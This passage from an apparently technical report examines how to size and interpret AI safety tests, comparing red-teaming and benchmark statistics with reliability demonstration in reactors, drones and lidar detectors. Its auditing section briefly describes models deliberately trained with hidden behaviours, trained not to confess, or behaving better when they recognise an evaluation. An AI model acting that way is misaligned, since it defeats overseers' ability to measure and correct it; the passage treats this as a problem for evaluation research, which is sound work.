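When the acceptable rate is half of p, each clean trial multiplies the odds by about e^(−p/2), so n clean trials multiply them by e^(−np/2). A failure is twice as likely from the unacceptable model. One failure among n trials therefore multiplies the odds by about

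2 × e^(−np/2)

The two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when np equals ln 2, or 0.69, which for 520 prompts means a failure rate of 0.13 percent. Above that rate, the unacceptable model would probably fail at least once, so a clean result is stronger evidence. Below it, both models would usually get a clean result, so that result is weak evidence of which model was tested. A single failure still doubles or nearly doubles the odds, however rare the harm.

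Kaur describes a clean result as stronger evidence than a single failure when the unacceptable failure rate is 1 percent, but at that rate both results favour the acceptable model. The unacceptable model would fail 5.2 times on average and the acceptable one 2.6 times, so a single failure is more likely with the acceptable model. One failure counts against a model only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27 percent. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only in the narrow range from 0.13 to 0.27 percent.

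Everything above concerns how often a model fails, not whether it can produce a certain harmful output at all. One reproducible failure almost proves that it can, while trials without a failure are very weak evidence that it can't. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of evidence on these two questions, because doing so makes clean results look far weaker than they are.

### Working out a threshold from costs

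How small the evidence ratio should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model is the better choice if

P(unacceptable) × L ≤ P(acceptable)

Dividing both sides by L and by P(acceptable) shows that the odds after the test must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds (the odds before the test) multiplied by the evidence ratio, so the ratio must be no higher than

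1 / (L × prior odds)

When L is 100 and the odds are even, as for the regulator in the first section, the ratio must be no higher than 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent. The last number is just under the 100,000 independent prompts that Kaur treats as the most a test could feasibly have.

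The number of clean prompts needed depends only weakly on the starting odds and the cost ratio, L. If only one model in ten is unacceptable, the regulator needs 478 prompts instead of 915 at the 1 percent rate. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, whereas making the harm a hundred times rarer multiplies it by about a hundred. People who disagree widely about the cost ratio may therefore still agree on roughly how large a test should be, provided they agree on the failure rate it has to rule out.

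Kaur keeps L at 100 for all three failure rates, but L depends on the failure rate. If every failure did the same damage, a model that failed a hundredth as often would do a hundredth of the harm, and L would fall from 100 to 1. With even odds, the threshold would then be 1, and the regulator could release the model without any test. Requiring 92,097 prompts makes sense only if each failure is so severe that the total harm is just as large despite the lower rate, as with help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

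The rule also treats releasing an acceptable model as harmless, although a model with half the failure rate would still do half the harm. For severe harms, a much lower acceptable rate is easier to defend, and the test then needs fewer prompts. If the acceptable rate is 0.01 percent and the unacceptable one is 1 percent, 463 clean prompts are enough. However, a clean result then gives less information about models with rates in between.

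### An expert's campaign is one trial

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. An adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each prompt on the model's last reply, counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first attempt.

The upper bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If an evaluator wrongly counts 100 prompts in a failed campaign as 100 independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate per prompt is 3 percent. Correctly counting the campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the chance that another such campaign would succeed.

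One campaign can still be very informative if it usually succeeds against unacceptable models and rarely against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be its chance of finding the harm in an unacceptable model and q₀ its chance in an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the evidence ratio is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With q₁ at 90 percent and q₀ at 10 percent, the ratio is one-ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to reach the same ratio when distinguishing failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. The regulator in the earlier example would need three such campaigns, because two would divide the odds by 81, less than the required 100.

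If the attackers are skilled enough to also break 85 percent of acceptable models, a failed campaign gives a ratio of only two-thirds. Five such failures then provide less evidence than one failed campaign by more selective attackers. A red team's failure can therefore be weak evidence even when its success rate is high. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration, and real campaigns may be much less informative.

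To learn q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has the problem. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a blind exercise in which one team trained a model with a known defect and four other teams investigated it. Four teams give only a rough estimate, because even if all four had found the defect, the true detection rate could have been as low as 47 percent.

Automated investigators make the exercise easier to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents several that Anthropic's researchers built. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that one agent found the root cause of a model's misalignment in 10 to 13 percent of investigations, and that combining several investigations raised this to 42 percent. If such an agent never raises a false alarm, an investigation that finds nothing should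 lower a 50 percent suspicion of misalignment to 47 percent at the 13 percent detection rate, and to 37 percent at the combined rate. Without the measured rates, readers might take either result to mean that the model is not misaligned.

A detection rate for one defect may not apply to another. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours. Investigators' success in finding these behaviours varied greatly with the training method. They found behaviours learned from synthetic documents more easily than those learned from demonstrations, and training a model not to confess made the task harder still. An evaluator who uses only easy positive controls will overestimate q₁. The evaluator will also overestimate it if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better, while the positive control does not.

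Evaluators can also plant known effects in data to test whether a method detects them. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for audits of whether a model has an unfair advantage on a benchmark, for example from seeing its questions in training. In simulated audits with artificial advantages of various sizes, the method could not detect any of them with fewer than 200 groups of questions, so the developers registered a larger audit. Red teams could run a similar check before a campaign to avoid spending weeks on one that is unlikely to find the problem.

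The acceptable rate, q₀, is harder to measure because evaluators need a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If they know only an upper limit for q₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious result.

### Four cases in 328 prompts

Anthropic announced in *Claude 2* (July 2023) that its new Claude 2 model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test, but it gave no counts. The counts in Kaur's example from the first section, four bad cases among 328 prompts with five responses each, come from the model card.

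Four of 328 prompts is 1.2 percent. Dividing the same four cases by all 1,640 responses would be wrong, because the four are prompts and each may have produced several bad responses. It would give 0.24 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.07 to 0.62 percent, and make the model look five times as safe. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. If the other three each produced between one and five bad responses, and no other prompt produced any, the total was between 5 and 18, or 0.3 to 1.1 percent of responses.

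The rate per response is closer to the risk from a user who asks once, and the rate per prompt is closer to the risk from one who asks five times. A developer could report both rates without more testing, since it already has the grades for all the responses.

Test sets of these sizes also make it hard to support a claim that one model is twice as safe as another. If an older model failed on eight of 328 prompts and a newer one on four, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 40 percent of the time between equally safe models. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent with 80 percent power takes 3,679 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test for improvement. AdvBench would detect that drop 23 percent of the time, and a set of 2,100 items would detect it 59 percent.

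The counting unit can distort comparisons between attacks even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one method succeeded on 89 percent of prompts and another on 31 percent. The higher score came from picking the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the other method had only one response per prompt. If each response has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98 percent. The reported difference may therefore come mostly from the number of attempts.

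Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered prompts from another study to a small model 50 times each, and 83 percent of the prompts succeeded at least once. Some of those successes were probably harmless. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Prompts like the other nine should not count as trials, because answering them may be acceptable.

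Few developers publish enough detail for readers to check the unit. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. She proposes a reporting form that includes both numbers, the unit, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses. For its newest test, MLCommons is withholding each system's results for individual hazards until it can report them with margins of error, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). This prevents readers from relying on a weak result, but it also hides any hazard on which a system did very badly, where even a small sample would be informative.

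### Test prompts and ordinary use

A larger test helps only if its prompts resemble those that real users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways, by the words in each prompt and by a language model's representation of its meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the test prompts' similarity to each other was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

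Engineers who test reliability usually draw their trials from the operational profile, the mix of inputs a system receives in use. A test with no failures on a different mix puts no bound on the failure rate in use without some further assumption. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to a fifth of questions about drug doses, and such questions make up 0.5 percent of ordinary use. The model would give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 uses, but a test set without those questions would never reveal the problem, no matter how many prompts it had. A test set can also overstate the failure rate in use, as China's content test can, by including requests for help with crimes, which most people don't make.

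Running both test sets only partly solves the problem. On Kaur's other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. A model's result on one may therefore be weak evidence of its result on the other, and neither test set measures how the model handles everyday requests.

The sets' designers wanted prompts that resemble attacks, so it is unsurprising that the prompts are far from ordinary use. Their distance from real attacks matters more, but Kaur could not measure it because she knew of no large public collection of real attacks. Golchin and Wetter argue that this distance is also large. They found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", which they believe even unskilled attackers rarely use. A model could learn to refuse such phrases and still help an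 attacker who words the request more carefully. Their argument is plausible, but they based it on the wording of the prompts and did not use a sample of real attacks either. Kaur considers collecting such a sample a higher priority than adding prompts to the existing sets.

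## Reliability demonstration in safety-critical engineering

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and its users can only work out afterwards which failure rates a result with no failures would rule out. Engineers who build railway signals or reactor shutdown systems can first decide how much harm is tolerable, derive a required failure rate from that, and choose a confidence level. They then calculate how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. This test plan is called a reliability demonstration, and passing it shows, at the chosen confidence level, that the failure rate is below the required value.

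### From tolerable harm to a trial count

Suppose a chemical reactor overheats about once in ten years, and an explosion follows if the shutdown system then fails. If the plant's owner and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, the system may fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). To demonstrate this at 95 percent confidence, the system must get through 2,995 simulated demands without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula from the first section. Anyone who thinks this is too few has to dispute the tolerable harm, the rate of overheating or the confidence level, all of which are written down.

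The same steps work for a chatbot. If a developer would tolerate ten dangerous answers of a given kind a year, and users make a million relevant requests a year, the required failure rate is one in 100,000, and the test needs about 300,000 trials with no failures. A filter that catches nine in ten dangerous answers would relax the model's requirement to one in 10,000, which needs about 30,000 trials. The developer would also have to demonstrate the filter's catch rate on the kind of dangerous answers this model produces.

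China's 10 percent limit and AILuminate's 0.1 percent limit lack the first step, which is to set a tolerable amount of harm. Engineering methods for learned control software come closer to including it. GS and colleagues certify a controller for use only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the rate the user will tolerate. They count an episode as a failure if the controller breaks a safety limit or does not achieve its task. If only safety violations counted, a controller could pass by ending every episode immediately, just as a chatbot could pass a test for harmful responses by refusing every request.

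### The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems. It states the required failure rate as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, each ten times stricter than the one before. The level limits the chance of failure per demand for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and dangerous failures per hour for functions that act often or continuously. An annex to part 7 (IEC, 2000) lists how much failure-free experience each level requires.

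| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Clean demands at 95% / 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours at 95% / 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 / 460 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million / 460 million |
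| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

The trial counts follow the rule of three, 3/p, at 95 percent confidence. Raising the confidence to 99 percent changes the formula to 4.6/p, which requires about 50 percent more trials. Each higher SIL requires ten times as many trials.

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) calculates that, for a safety system that faces about one demand a year, SIL 4 means no more than one failure in 10,000 years. At the other end of the scale, *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that there is no SIL 0, so every safety function must have at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. China's content test sets its limit at the same rate, but its questions deliberately target the listed risks, unlike the demands that arise in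 a plant.

The table uses the strict end of each band. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the lenient end and so require a tenth as many demands, for example 3,000 instead of 30,000 for SIL 3. That is enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, which is all that SIL 3 requires. The IEC's 30,000 would show a rate below one in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4. This tenfold disagreement is a good argument for standards to specify a single rate instead of a band.

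Developers rarely carry out the demonstration. The annex is guidance, and it covers existing software with a record of use. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that IEC 61508 sets a reliability requirement for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. The standard recommends development methods instead. They know of very few cases in which a developer had shown the required reliability to an assessor's satisfaction.

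Engineering standards also contain unexplained numbers. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites EN 50129, a railway signalling standard that recommends a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and 4 without explanation. A million hours without a dangerous failure give an upper bound of three dangerous failures per million hours, which meets only SIL 1 under IEC 61508's limits. EN 50129 also calls for safety analysis and documentation, so the operating hours are only part of the evidence.

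### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Engineers call the false-pass rate the consumer's risk, because the public or the buyer suffers if a bad product passes. The false-alarm rate is the producer's risk. A complete plan specifies an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one. It limits the consumer's risk at the unacceptable rate and the producer's risk at the acceptable rate.

The next table extends the first section's example of 299 and 473 trials to plans that allow more failures. Each plan limits the consumer's risk to 5 percent for a model with a 1 percent failure rate.

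| Allowed failures | Trials | Producer's risk if the failure rate is 0.1% | Producer's risk if it is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | 41% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% | 29% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 1,049 | under 0.1% | 10% |

To have a 95 percent chance of passing a test that allows no failures, at 95 percent confidence, a model needs a failure rate of about one fifty-eighth of the limit. A developer with a model that fails 0.3 percent of the time would do better to run 1,049 trials than to risk the failure-free test with 299.

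Narrowing the gap between the two rates requires many more trials. With an unacceptable rate of 1 percent and an acceptable rate of 0.5 percent, the values Kaur uses, keeping both risks at 5 percent takes about 3,100 trials with 22 allowed failures.

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose someone runs 299 trials, sees a failure, extends the test to 473 trials to try to use the second row, and extends it to 628 after another failure. Each row alone has a consumer's risk of 5 percent, but the whole procedure passes the bad model about 9 percent of the time.

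### Stopping a test early

A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every trial without raising the risks in this way. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the model is bad divided by their probability if it is good. If a bad model fails 1 percent of the time and a good one 0.1 percent, each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.

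The model passes when the ratio falls to

consumer's risk / (1 − producer's risk)

and fails when it rises to

(1 − consumer's risk) / producer's risk

If both risks are 5 percent, these limits are 1/19 and 19. The test continues while the ratio is between them. The ratio depends only on the numbers of failures and clean trials, so the tester can write out the rule in advance.

| Failures so far | The model passes at trial | The model fails if the latest failure came by trial |
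|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | does not apply |
| 1 | 581 | never fails on one failure |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |

For example, a model that fails on trials 60 and 150 fails the test at trial 150. If its second failure comes at trial 300 instead, the test continues, and the model passes at trial 837 if it has no more failures.

The comparable fixed plan, which also keeps both risks at 5 percent or less, runs 628 trials and allows two failures. The sequential test needs about 410 trials on average for the good model and 240 for the bad one. A tester using the fixed plan can get part of the reduction for bad models by stopping at the third failure, which comes after about 290 trials on average. However, a sequential test can run well past 628 trials, so it is hard to fit into a fixed period of access such as the 10 business days METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1. It is most useful when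 each trial is expensive and the results arrive one at a time, as in AISI's long network attacks.

### Flight hours for delivery drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies some small drones mainly through durability and reliability testing, in which they must fly for long enough without a serious failure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone, allow no failure that leads to a loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment (leaving the planned area), or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

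The FAA and each applicant agree on the number of flight hours as part of a "means of compliance", and the number depends on the reliability that the applicant proposes to meet. For example, an applicant would need about 3,000 flight hours without a disqualifying failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that such failures happen no more than once per 1,000 hours. Three drones that each fly eight hours a day would take 125 days to log those hours.

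Tolerable harm determines who may use the scheme. According to ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a study for the FAA, the scheme is open only to "low-risk" drones, which have limited kinetic energy, stay below 400 feet and do not fly over open-air crowds. The FAA first tied the testing to the population density below the drone, but in its criteria for an Amazon drone, the FAA (2022) based it on operating limits instead. ASSURE describes the required hours as moving to a "reliability category". Such changes disrupt applicants' budgets and test plans. The initial estimate for the whole certification was 90 days, but after two and a half years ASSURE knew of only a few companies that had reached the main flight tests.

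Some drones land by themselves when they detect a fault, and the Small UAV Coalition, which represents drone makers, argued that landing in a safer place should not count as a failure in the FAA's test. The FAA disagreed because the test measures reliability, and a separate test covers what happens when something breaks. An AI developer could keep the same distinction by reporting how often a model produces a dangerous answer separately from how often a filter stops it.

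ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) requires applicants to have at least three identical drones, a fixed version of the hardware and software, and a record of every anomaly. Applicants must fly a representative mix of missions, including at least three flights at 105 percent of the maximum take-off weight and three at each temperature limit. They must also cut the radio link, disable a motor and block the satellite navigation at least once each, with no loss of control or containment.

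These special cases are very weak statistical evidence. Three clean flights give an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate in that condition, and one success gives a bound of 95 percent. Engineers can accept this because physics connects the conditions. A drone that flies well at 105 percent of its maximum weight will almost certainly fly at 95 percent. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so three safe answers in Welsh are little evidence that the next one will be safe, however well the model does in English.

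### Inputs that match real use

The test inputs have to come from the operational profile, but the IEC's annex is slightly inconsistent about how closely they must match it. Their distribution must equal the profile in tests, but only has to be "similar" when a company relies on past operation.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it does not perform its normal function. The maker's operating records leave such periods out. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

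The effect of a mismatch is easy to calculate. If a share e of real inputs is of a kind missing from the test, and the test gives an upper bound of b, the failure rate in use can be as high as

(1 − e) × b + e

About 30,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.01 percent on the failure rate. If 1 percent of real inputs are of a kind the test didn't cover, the bound for actual use rises to 1.01 percent, since the system could fail on all of them. More trials with the old inputs barely reduce that bound. The share of untested kinds of input has to be smaller than the failure rate that the test is meant to demonstrate.

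For software with long, complicated inputs, Ladkin and Littlewood go further and say that the exact recorded inputs would have to occur again. That is stricter than sampling theory requires. A random sample of last month's requests to a chatbot supports a bound on next month's failure rate, even if nobody repeats a request, as long as both months' requests come from the same distribution.

Developers of popular models can draw such a sample from real traffic if their privacy rules allow. But the profile changes as people find new uses for a model and respond to its failures. Suppose one request in a million uses a wording that always produces a dangerous answer. If the wording spreads online until one request in 1,000 uses it, the failure rate rises a thousandfold even though the model has not changed.

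Engineering schemes mostly leave deliberate attackers out of the statistics. The FAA covers hacking in a separate security assessment, and flight hours do not count towards it. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that a malicious insider could use the maintenance mode to disable a system almost continuously, but treat this as outside their method. A language model therefore needs one claim about ordinary users, which a demonstration can support, and another about attackers, which red-team campaigns of the kind Kaur describes would have to support.

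One alternative to a profile is to spread the tests evenly over all possible inputs. In the IEC's example, a shutdown system depends on two measurements, and checking it to within 1 percent of each measurement's range takes 10,000 tests. By the same formula, a third measurement would raise the number to a million. This method is hard to apply to written requests, which can't be reduced to a short list of measurements.

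### Independent demands and reliable detection

Reactor protection software is one of the few kinds that suit the method well because, as Ladkin and Littlewood explain, some of these systems start from a fixed state, monitor the plant's readings for a short time, act, and then reset. If nothing carries over from one demand to the next, each demand is an independent trial. Real demands are far too rare to supply thousands of trials, so testers have to simulate them, and they have to get the mix of simulated emergencies right.

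Their other example is an operating system with 100 million hours of use and no recorded failure. By their reading of the limits, this would be more than enough for SIL 3 if each hour were a separate trial. But the software carries information over from hour to hour, so the hours are not separate, and a trial is the whole run from switching the system on to switching it off, which may last months.

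A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh resembles the reactor system more than the operating system. Random sampling of words doesn't invalidate the formulas, which require only independent trials with a constant failure rate. Each conversation counts as one trial, however many replies it contains. Trials are no longer independent if the model retains information from earlier conversations, or if several agents work from the same files, because one mistake can then cause many others.

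The tester must also detect every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with no false alarms. That is realistic for a valve that either closes or doesn't, but not for a grader who judges text. If the grader catches only a share s of failures, a clean run of n trials gives an upper bound of about

3 / (n × s)

A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed. This correction works only if s, the share of failures the grader catches, holds for the failures the model actually makes. If a grader never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

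The difficulty of detecting failures also limits what developers can learn from a model already in use. A chatbot that handles a million requests a day would produce enough data in one day to bound its failure rate at three in a million, if someone checked every answer and found no failures. A reactor protection system would never face that many demands in service. But users do not report most bad answers, and a user who asks a chatbot for help with a crime has no reason to report that it helped.

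### A frozen design and a restart after each fix

The IEC lets companies add up operating hours from several sites only if the software version is identical. A "proven in use" claim based on such hours can require a year or more of records. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) objects that these rules may stop developers from quickly improving a machine-learning component by retraining it. The objection is fair, but the old model's record still does not apply to the retrained one. Claude Fable 5 had a successor within five months, which is less than the year of records a claim can require.

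In AI research, Bai and colleagues apply a strict freeze to robot control programs. Once a program is finished, they compute a digital fingerprint of its files, and only then do they draw the table layouts for the exam. In later use, the software checks the fingerprint before every run. Their frozen programs succeeded in 148 of 150 further runs on new layouts, which gives an upper bound of 4.1 percent on the average failure rate for that mix of tasks. To freeze a chatbot as strictly, a company would have to freeze the hidden instructions, filters and tools as well as the model.

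After a failure, the developer usually changes something, and the trial count should then restart. Suppose a model fails on trial 200, the developer retrains it, and the new version passes the next 99 trials. Only those 99 trials count for the new version, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 percent, not the 1 percent that a full run without failures would give.

Restarting does not help if the fixes don't work. Suppose a model's failure rate is 1 percent, and the developer makes a useless change after every failure and begins a new run of 299 trials. The developer will get a clean run by luck after about 1,900 trials on average. A regulator therefore needs to know about the failed runs and judge whether each fix removed the cause. Each fix also has to be tested on new items, since the model may have learned to handle only the exact prompt it failed on.

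The Small UAV Coalition, representing drone makers, proposed a milder rule, under which the FAA would adjust the test hours in proportion to the risk after a failure with a known cause and a proven remedy. The FAA kept the power to reset the hours to zero, but said it would decide according to how much redesign was necessary. That is sensible for a drone, because a new latch on the cargo door doesn't change the motors, so the earlier hours are still evidence of the motors' reliability.

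Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on any subject, so the whole trial count should restart. Adding a filter that can only block answers cannot create a dangerous answer, so earlier clean trials still count towards the bound on dangerous answers. The developer would only have to repeat the test for over-refusal.

Whether frequent restarts are practical depends on the required failure rate. At two minutes per answer, grading 2,995 answers by hand takes about 100 hours, which a large developer could manage for every release. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, grading would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of work for one person.

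### A test of lidar detectors

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) applied the zero-failure calculation to machine-learning detectors that mark the cars in each lidar frame. Lidar sensors scan a vehicle's surroundings with laser light. The relevant car-safety standard, ISO 21448, starts from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, from which engineers can derive limits for its parts. Patel and Jung took the detector's limit as given and asked how much data it takes to show that the detector meets it.

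Patel and Jung's detector combines four neural networks and rejects a detection if their outputs differ too much or are too uncertain. The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames. Before computing any results, Patel and Jung set limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent and an error probability of 5 percent. The 1 percent limit requires at least 299 independent units of data to choose the cut-off for rejection and another 368 to test it. Testing requires more data because it splits the 5 percent error probability between an upper and a lower bound.

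The result depended almost entirely on the unit counted. The 6,019 frames in the nuScenes validation set come from only 150 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each, and consecutive frames show nearly the same view. When Patel and Jung counted frames, the test was conclusive in 168 of the 240 cases where they reused a cut-off under new conditions. When they counted whole recordings, it was conclusive in five, all at a much looser limit of 10 percent. Neither nuScenes nor KITTI, the other data set, has enough recordings to demonstrate even the 1 percent limit. Patel and Jung added the count by recording after fixing the rest of their plan. A plan should specify the unit as well as the trial count.

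The limit was even harder to demonstrate in rain, because the nuScenes validation data include only 24 daylight rain scenes, and at most 12 were available for a test. Twelve scenes without a failure give an upper bound of 22 percent on the failure rate. Demonstrating the 1 percent limit in rain would take at least 667 scenes, counting both stages.

The results by frame overstate the evidence, but they suggest that testing each condition separately is worthwhile. Cut-offs that kept wrong detections below 10 percent in clear weather often failed to do so in rain. Other cut-offs met the 1 percent limit in new conditions but kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections, so the vehicle would have ignored most of the cars its detector had found. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target, for missed objects, which would serve the same purpose as China's limit on over-refusal.

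For a language model, the conditions might be ten languages, each with a 1 percent limit on the failure rate. Patel and Jung advise dividing the error probability among the results when a safety argument relies on several, but whether this is necessary depends on the decision. If the developer will release the model only when it passes in all ten languages, 299 failure-free trials in each are enough, because a model that exceeds the limit in one language must still pass that language's test. If the developer will release it in whichever languages it passes, a model that exceeds the limit in all ten has up to a 40 percent chance of passing in at least one. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 528 failure-free trials per language.

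## Failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing

Demonstrating reliability by testing is practical for a failure rate of one in 1,000 and, with enough money, one in 100,000. Civil aviation allows some aircraft equipment a far lower rate, no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this at 95 percent confidence requires about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day about 820 years.

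### The hours behind the aviation target

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that fails at exactly this rate runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

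Developers normally repair a program after each failure, so its failure rate falls during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this decline and extrapolates it. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would almost never cause a failure.

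Testing takes much less time if a system acts rarely and each test is quick. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Chatbots can also be tested faster, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent each, 3 billion test conversations would cost $30 million. Grading them by hand at two minutes per answer would take 100 million hours, so software would have to do it.

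Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that doubts about the test itself, such as whether it detects every failure, then matter more.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines evidence from reliability growth models, long runs without failure, redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence reached a limit as the reliability requirement became stricter, and all of them combined often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

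A simple calculation shows the limit for clean runs. Suppose that an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for the next 10,000 without failing, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so for the next billion.

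Other writers often cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure rate of one in 10 million demands, and the newer UK EPR design needs one in a billion. This raises the number of failure-free demands needed to demonstrate the rate by testing from 30 million to 3 billion.

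### Several programs with the same mistake

Engineers can show very low failure rates for hardware by combining redundant parts. Suppose each of three control units fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate that takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate. If the units fail independently, all three fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours. Separate power supplies and housings make independence plausible, but hardware can still have a common weakness. An aircraft once crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

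N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. With three versions that each fail with probability p, the vote fails if at least two fail together. If they are independent, the chance of this is

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, the system's failure probability is about 3 in a trillion per run, or about one failure in 90 million hours at one run a second. If the versions always failed together, the system would fail about once in 280 hours, as often as a single program.

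*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some students made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

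The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students. They blamed a casual development process and predicted that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own studies had either reported higher failure rates or reported no rates, and had not tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then used a process closely related to the critics' own on 20 programs and also rejected independence, which is strong evidence against blaming the student programmers.

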